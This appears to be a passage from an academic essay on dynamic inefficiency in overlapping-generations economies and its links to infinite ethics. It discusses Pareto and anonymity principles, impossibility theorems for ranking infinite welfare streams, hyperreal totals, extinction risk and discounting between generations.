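Real economies are hard to test for inefficiency because returns are uncertain, and safe government bonds often pay less than the growth rate while risky capital pays more. In 1989 Andrew Abel and co-authors avoided choosing between these rates by asking whether capital pays out more than the economy puts into new investment. According to Bloise and Reichlin (2023), in *Low safe interest rates*, the United States passed this test for 1929 to 1985, but François Geerolf found in 2018 that no advanced economy clearly did on newer data. Hellwig (2024), in *Dynamic Efficiency and Inefficiency in a Class of Overlapping-Generations Economies*, argues that if growth is steady and people hold a safe asset, its return should be compared with growth, however high the average return on risky assets. If people hold only risky assets, he uses the guaranteed return they would value as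 much as the risky one. Bloise and Reichlin object to comparing the average safe rate with average growth because growth tends to be low when people most need extra income, which makes a transfer that depends on growth worth less than its average suggests. Hellwig makes a similar adjustment when population growth is uncertain, so they disagree less than it first appears. For the United States between 1950 and 2018, Bloise and Reichlin use an average real safe rate of 1.22% and average growth of 3.17%. In their simplified model, the adjustment is too small to close this gap unless people are implausibly averse to risk, so they classify the economy as inefficient. They also warn that a debt rollover could still fail, because a long run of low growth would let the debt outgrow the income of the people who have to buy it.

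## What the result means for infinite ethics and future generations

Samuelson's economy is inefficient because a feasible change would make everyone in it better off. Concluding that the change would also make the world better requires one ethical principle, which Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, calls Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in one world and none are worse off, that world is better.

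Total utility is infinite under both autarky and the transfer chain, so comparing totals gives no reason to prefer the chain. The Pareto principle gives a reason without adding up welfare, but in infinite worlds it conflicts with other principles that look almost as obvious.

### Better for every person, worse at every date

Suppose that each generation is twice as large as the one before. (This illustration doesn't come from the literature.) Each young person has 2 units of the good, the old have none, and utility is c1 + 0.75c2, so people would rather consume when young. Autarky is an equilibrium at constant prices, because a unit sold in youth buys one unit in old age, which adds only 0.75 to utility. Everyone gets a utility of 2.

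If each young person gives one unit to the old, each old person receives two, because there are two young people for each old one. A whole life is then worth 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5, and everyone gains 0.5.

The chain makes every person better off, but it lowers total welfare at every date because each unit moves from a young person, who values it at 1, to an old person, who values it at 0.75. At a date with eight young people and four old ones, for example, the young eat 16 units between them under autarky, for a total utility of 16. With the chain, the young eat 8 units and the old eat 8, for a total utility of 8 + 6 = 14.

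Every person can gain while every date shows a loss only if there is no last date. Suppose one old person and two young people are alive at date 1, and the world ends after date 3. The losses at the three dates are 0.5, 1 and 2, which total 3.5. The first old person gains 1.5 and the next six people gain 0.5 each, but the last eight give a unit, receive nothing and lose 1 each. The total across people is therefore also a loss of 3.5.

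More generally, suppose a unit in old age is worth b times a unit in youth and the population grows by a factor G. The chain benefits every person if b is above 1/G, and it lowers welfare at every date if b is below 1. In Samuelson's two-period economy b is 2, so the chain benefits every person and raises welfare at every date. The conflict arises only when b is between 1/G and 1, which means that people prefer to eat early but population growth more than makes up for the wait.

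The philosopher James Cain described a conflict of this kind in 1995, in a case that Askell quotes. Immortal people fill an infinite universe, and all of them are happy except those inside a sphere of suffering, which grows by a foot a year. At every moment, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are suffering. But the sphere eventually reaches each person, who then suffers forever.

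Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, adapts the case to overlapping lives. One person is born at each date and lives for two periods. The first person's utility is −2 and then 4, the second's is −8 and then 16, the third's is −32 and then 64, and so on. Every life is good on balance, but at every date the young person's misery outweighs the old person's happiness. Jonsson doesn't mention Samuelson or Shell, so the link to their economy is an inference, but the mechanism is the same. Each person's loss is followed by a larger gain, but by then the next person is suffering a still larger loss.

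Jonsson finds it decisive that everyone in this world has a life worth living. Askell also gives priority to people, and describes a case in which the same people will exist whatever happens, because they grow from frozen embryos. Under one policy, three of them live in each generation, with a utility of 1 each. Under the other, one lives in each generation, with a utility of 2. The first policy produces more utility in every generation, 3 against 2, but it seems to benefit no one, because each person has half the welfare they would have under the second.

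The argument for counting by date is that dates, unlike people, have a natural order. Jonsson compares two worlds with no people in common, one with welfare levels of 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, ... and the other with 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, .... If welfare is added up in order of date, the first world's running total is always higher. Askell, who counts by person, concludes that neither world is better and that they aren't equally good either. Counting by person therefore leaves many worlds unranked. This is a real drawback, but it doesn't affect Samuelson's economy, where the same people exist either way and all of them gain.

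### Equal treatment in an endless corridor

Anonymity is the principle that a world becomes neither better nor worse if people swap levels of welfare. It expresses the idea that everyone counts equally.

In a hotel whose corridor has no end in either direction, each guest's welfare depends only on their room, and the levels in order are …, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, …. If everyone moves up one room, each guest's welfare doubles, so by the Pareto principle the move makes the world better. But there is still exactly one guest at each level, because the guest who had 1/2 now has 1, the guest who had 1 now has 2, and so on. If anonymity covers rearrangements of infinitely many people, it implies that the two worlds are equally good.

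This problem does not arise in Hellwig's hotel, because the hotel has a first room and the lowest level drops off the list when everyone moves up.

The corridor is another illustration, but it has published precedents. Askell shifts the levels …, −1, 0, 1, 2, … by one place, and Lauwers's *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (2014) gives a similar example by Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel. Everyone gains in each case, so weakening Pareto to apply only when everyone gains would not remove the conflict.

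Most writers restrict anonymity instead, and Lauwers gives a good reason to. Suppose that in one world 99 of every 100 generations have a welfare of 1 and the rest have 0, while in another only 1 in every 100 has a welfare of 1 and the rest have 0. Both worlds contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so a rearrangement turns either world into the other, and unrestricted anonymity implies that they are equally good.

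*Finite anonymity* applies only to rearrangements of finitely many people. It can't conflict with Pareto, because if finitely many people swap welfare levels and someone gains, someone else must lose. It doesn't apply to the corridor, because infinitely many people move there.

But finite anonymity is a weak guarantee of equal treatment. Askell describes a rule devised by Lauwers that values a list of welfare levels by the level its even-numbered places approach. The rule ignores the half of all people in odd-numbered places, so it values 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 5, 1, 5, 1, … equally. It still satisfies finite anonymity, because finitely many swaps don't change the level that the even-numbered places approach.

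Samuelson's chain is still an improvement over autarky. Only the list of levels under autarky contains a 0, so no rearrangement turns it into the list under the chain. Someone who accepts unrestricted anonymity can therefore still prefer the chain, but can't appeal to Pareto as a general principle.

### The price of a complete ranking

Finite anonymity and Pareto are compatible, but together they make it hard to rank every possible future. Economists usually represent a future as an infinite list of welfare levels, one for each generation, with each level between 0 and 1 in the standard case. A ranking is complete if it covers every pair of lists. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

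*Strong Pareto* requires a list to rank higher if some generation is better off and none is worse off. *Weak Pareto* requires this only when every generation is better off. The main results are these:

- Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no complete, transitive ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity. Continuity means that small changes to a list can't cause jumps in its ranking, where the size of a change is the largest gap at any one date. Diamond, who published the growth model with capital in the same year, credited the result to Menahem Yaari.
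- Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity in 2003. They proved that no rule giving each list a real number, with higher numbers for better lists, satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity.
- Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that a complete, transitive ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity can't be measurable. In other words, if someone drew two lists at random, the event that the first is at least as good as the second would have no well-defined probability.
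- Lauwers proved in 2010 that the problem remains when every level is either 0 or 1, even if Pareto demands a higher ranking only when infinitely many generations gain and none loses. With finite anonymity, such a ranking is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly.

In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson used the axiom of choice to prove that complete rankings satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity exist. This axiom allows mathematicians to pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Zame showed that, if a further axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent, the proof can't rely instead on the weaker axiom of dependent choice, which is enough for almost all of economics. As a result, nobody can write down such a ranking and use it.

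Zame also claimed that almost all pairs of futures would be ranked as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, give a counterexample in which almost all pairs have a strict ranking. They confirm that the paper's other theorems are correct.

The theorems limit complete rankings, but the inefficiency claim needs only one comparison, which strong Pareto settles. The theorems matter more for choosing between efficient outcomes, where some generations gain and others lose. Even then, the gains and losses can be added up if a choice affects only finitely many generations, but the comparison becomes seriously difficult when infinitely many gain and infinitely many lose.

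### Measuring infinite totals

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) keeps strong Pareto and finite anonymity and tries to measure how much better one infinite future is than another. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite numbers and come from nonstandard analysis. Brown and Geanakoplos also used nonstandard analysis to give the hotel a last room.

The method represents an infinite total by its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, these are 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls the number they represent ω. The total of 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω, and changing the first term of 1 + 1 + 1 + … to 0 gives a total of ω − 1.

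Ord doesn't discuss Samuelson's economy, but the method applies easily to it. In order of birth, the utilities under autarky are 0, 1, 1, 1, …, which total ω − 1. Under the chain they are 1, 2, 2, 2, …, which total 2ω − 1. The difference is ω, or one unit for each person on the list.

In the economy with a doubling population, the method gives an infinite gain if the list contains people in order of birth, and an infinite loss if it contains dates. It therefore can't settle whether people or dates matter. Ord also says the method needs an order or a starting point, and he sees no way to apply it to an unordered set of people.

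Some totals remain indeterminate. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … alternate between ever larger positive and negative numbers, so whether the sum is positive depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. If these cases are left open, Ord's method ranks futures the same way as the older *overtaking criterion*, which counts one future as better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead. The ranking is incomplete, but theorems by Zame and Lauwers show that any usable ranking must be. Ord's method adds a measure of how much better one future is than another.

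### A last date that nobody knows

These difficulties may still matter even if the world will end someday, because Samuelson's chain of transfers from young to old can survive as long as nobody knows the last date. If the date is known, the chain breaks down.

Suppose that in the two-period economy the world ends after each date with probability q. A young person who gives up their unit gets a utility of 2 if the world survives and 0 if it doesn't, so their expected utility is 2(1 − q). Keeping the unit gives them 1, so joining the chain is worthwhile whenever q is below one half. No one refuses, because no one ever knows that they are last. If everyone knew that q would rise above one half at date 500, person 500 would refuse, so person 499 would refuse too, and so on back to date 1.

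If q is constant and above zero, the world is certain to end eventually. Whoever is young then will have given away everything and will get nothing in return. If q is 1%, there will be 100 generations on average. Each young person expects to get 1.98 instead of 1, but the last one will get 0.

The expected gain is an argument for accepting this, since everyone faces the same odds and would take them out of self-interest. Total welfare can't fall either, because the first old person's gain already offsets the last person's loss. The argument against it is that everyone knows somebody will starve so that the others can have more. Not knowing who doesn't make that person's life any better, and someone who gives priority to the worst off has reason to object.

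That objection can't be absolute, because it would also rule out road traffic, which is certain to kill somebody. But the size of the loss and the victim's consent both matter, so expected gain is a good defence of small or voluntary transfers but a poor defence of forcing people to stake everything. If each young person gives only a quarter of their unit, the last one still has 0.75 and the others get 1.25. People who buy Samuelson's slip of paper choose the risk, unlike those in a compulsory scheme.

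The chance of extinction also makes futures easier to rank. The economist John Quiggin suggested in the comments on his 2007 blog post, *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations*, that a small constant chance of extinction avoids Diamond's impossibility result. Distant generations are unlikely to exist, so expected total welfare is finite. Michael Greinecker, later a co-author of the correction to Zame, objected that for any fraction, however small, some future generations would then have less than that fraction of the present generation's weight. If q is 1%, generation 1,000 has about one 23,000th of the weight of generation 1. This objection is weaker here than against ordinary discounting, because the weights reflect how likely people are to exist, not how much they matter.

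The remedy also depends on the risk staying constant. Ord points out that if the risk declines, the expected duration of the future can be infinite even though the future is finite. For example, suppose that a world that reaches date t ends just after it with probability 1/(t + 1). Generation t then exists with probability 1/t. The world is certain to end, but the expected number of generations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

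### Equal weight for later generations

Many economists discount future welfare simply because it comes later. Quiggin (2008), in *Equity between overlapping generations*, argues that the overlap between generations rules this out. With a 3% annual discount rate and 25 years between generations, a 50-year-old's lifetime welfare counts about twice as much as their child's and four times as much as their grandchild's. All three can be alive at once, so discounting is unfair to people who already exist.

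Quiggin proves a more general result by assuming that a change is better if it raises some people's lifetime welfare and lowers nobody's, and also if it raises total welfare at some dates and lowers it at none. Moving a unit of welfare from person 1's youth to their old age doesn't change their lifetime welfare, and then moving it to person 2, who is young when person 1 is old, doesn't change the total at that date. Repeating these two steps can move the unit to any later generation without making the world better or worse, so all generations must have equal weight.

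One reader of the 2007 post doubted that equality carries over in this way. I might owe equal treatment to A, and A might owe it to B, without my owing it to B. Quiggin's proof assumes a single transitive ranking for society as a whole, so it doesn't rely on personal obligations like these. Anyone who accepts the assumption has to accept the conclusion.

The proof covers only a finite number of dates. With an endless future, its assumptions about lifetimes and dates can contradict each other. In Jonsson's world of overlapping lives, every lifetime is better and every date is worse than in a world where everyone's utility is always 0, so the assumptions imply that each world is better than the other. Quiggin doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows directly. Extending the argument to an infinite future requires either restricting it to changes that affect finitely many generations or giving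 up one of the two assumptions.

Everyone gains from Samuelson's chain, so the case for it holds however this debate turns out. Even a planner who discounts heavily should prefer it.

### When different people are born

Samuelson's model holds the population fixed, but real policies affect who is born. A pension scheme changes when people marry and have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Jonsson assumes that two possible futures eventually have no people in common. The Pareto principle then doesn't apply, because nobody who exists in only one future is better off there than in the other.

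Jonsson cites the philosopher John Broome for a natural way round this when the populations are finite and equal in size. The method pairs each person in one world with a person in the other. A world is better if its member of every pair is at least as well off as the other member, and its member of at least one pair is better off.

This test needs a restriction in infinite worlds. Without one, if we pair each guest in the endless corridor with the guest one room up, the test ranks the corridor as better than itself.

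Jonsson therefore pairs people by date of birth, comparing the welfare of whoever is born at date t in each future. This follows from Derek Parfit's view that it should make no moral difference if our choices change who will exist. Suppose that conserving a resource gives every generation a welfare of 2, while depleting it gives the first two generations 3 and all later ones 1. The Pareto principle can't rank these futures if the people in them differ. Once people are paired by date, conservation is better under a principle that allows finitely many generations to be worse off.

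The same pairing justifies calling Samuelson's chain an improvement, although Jonsson doesn't apply it to that case. Whoever is born at each date gets 2 instead of 1, even if the chain changes who that person is.

Jonsson's approach can conflict with the Pareto principle when the same people exist in both worlds. Suppose an island has room for one person at a time, and the people again come from frozen embryos. Conditions are good in every second period under one policy and in every fourth period under another. Both policies produce infinitely many good periods, so someone could rearrange the births to make some people better off under the second policy and nobody worse off. Jonsson's approach compares people by date of birth, so it still ranks the second policy as worse. Jonsson accepts this result on the grounds that the order in which particular people live shouldn't matter.

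Pairing by date also requires the same number of births at each date, and transfers to the old may change how many children people have. In a 2007 paper, Mikhail Golosov, Larry Jones and Michèle Tertilt proposed two definitions of efficiency for when population size can change. One compares only the people who are alive in both outcomes. The other includes everyone who could be born, which means assigning a level of welfare to never existing. When population sizes differ, higher welfare per person isn't enough to show that an outcome is better. Jonsson compares a future with a billion people in each generation, all at a welfare of 2, to one with ten people in each generation, all at 2.1. Everyone in the second future is better off than anyone in the first, but a person who cares about total welfare has little reason to prefer it.
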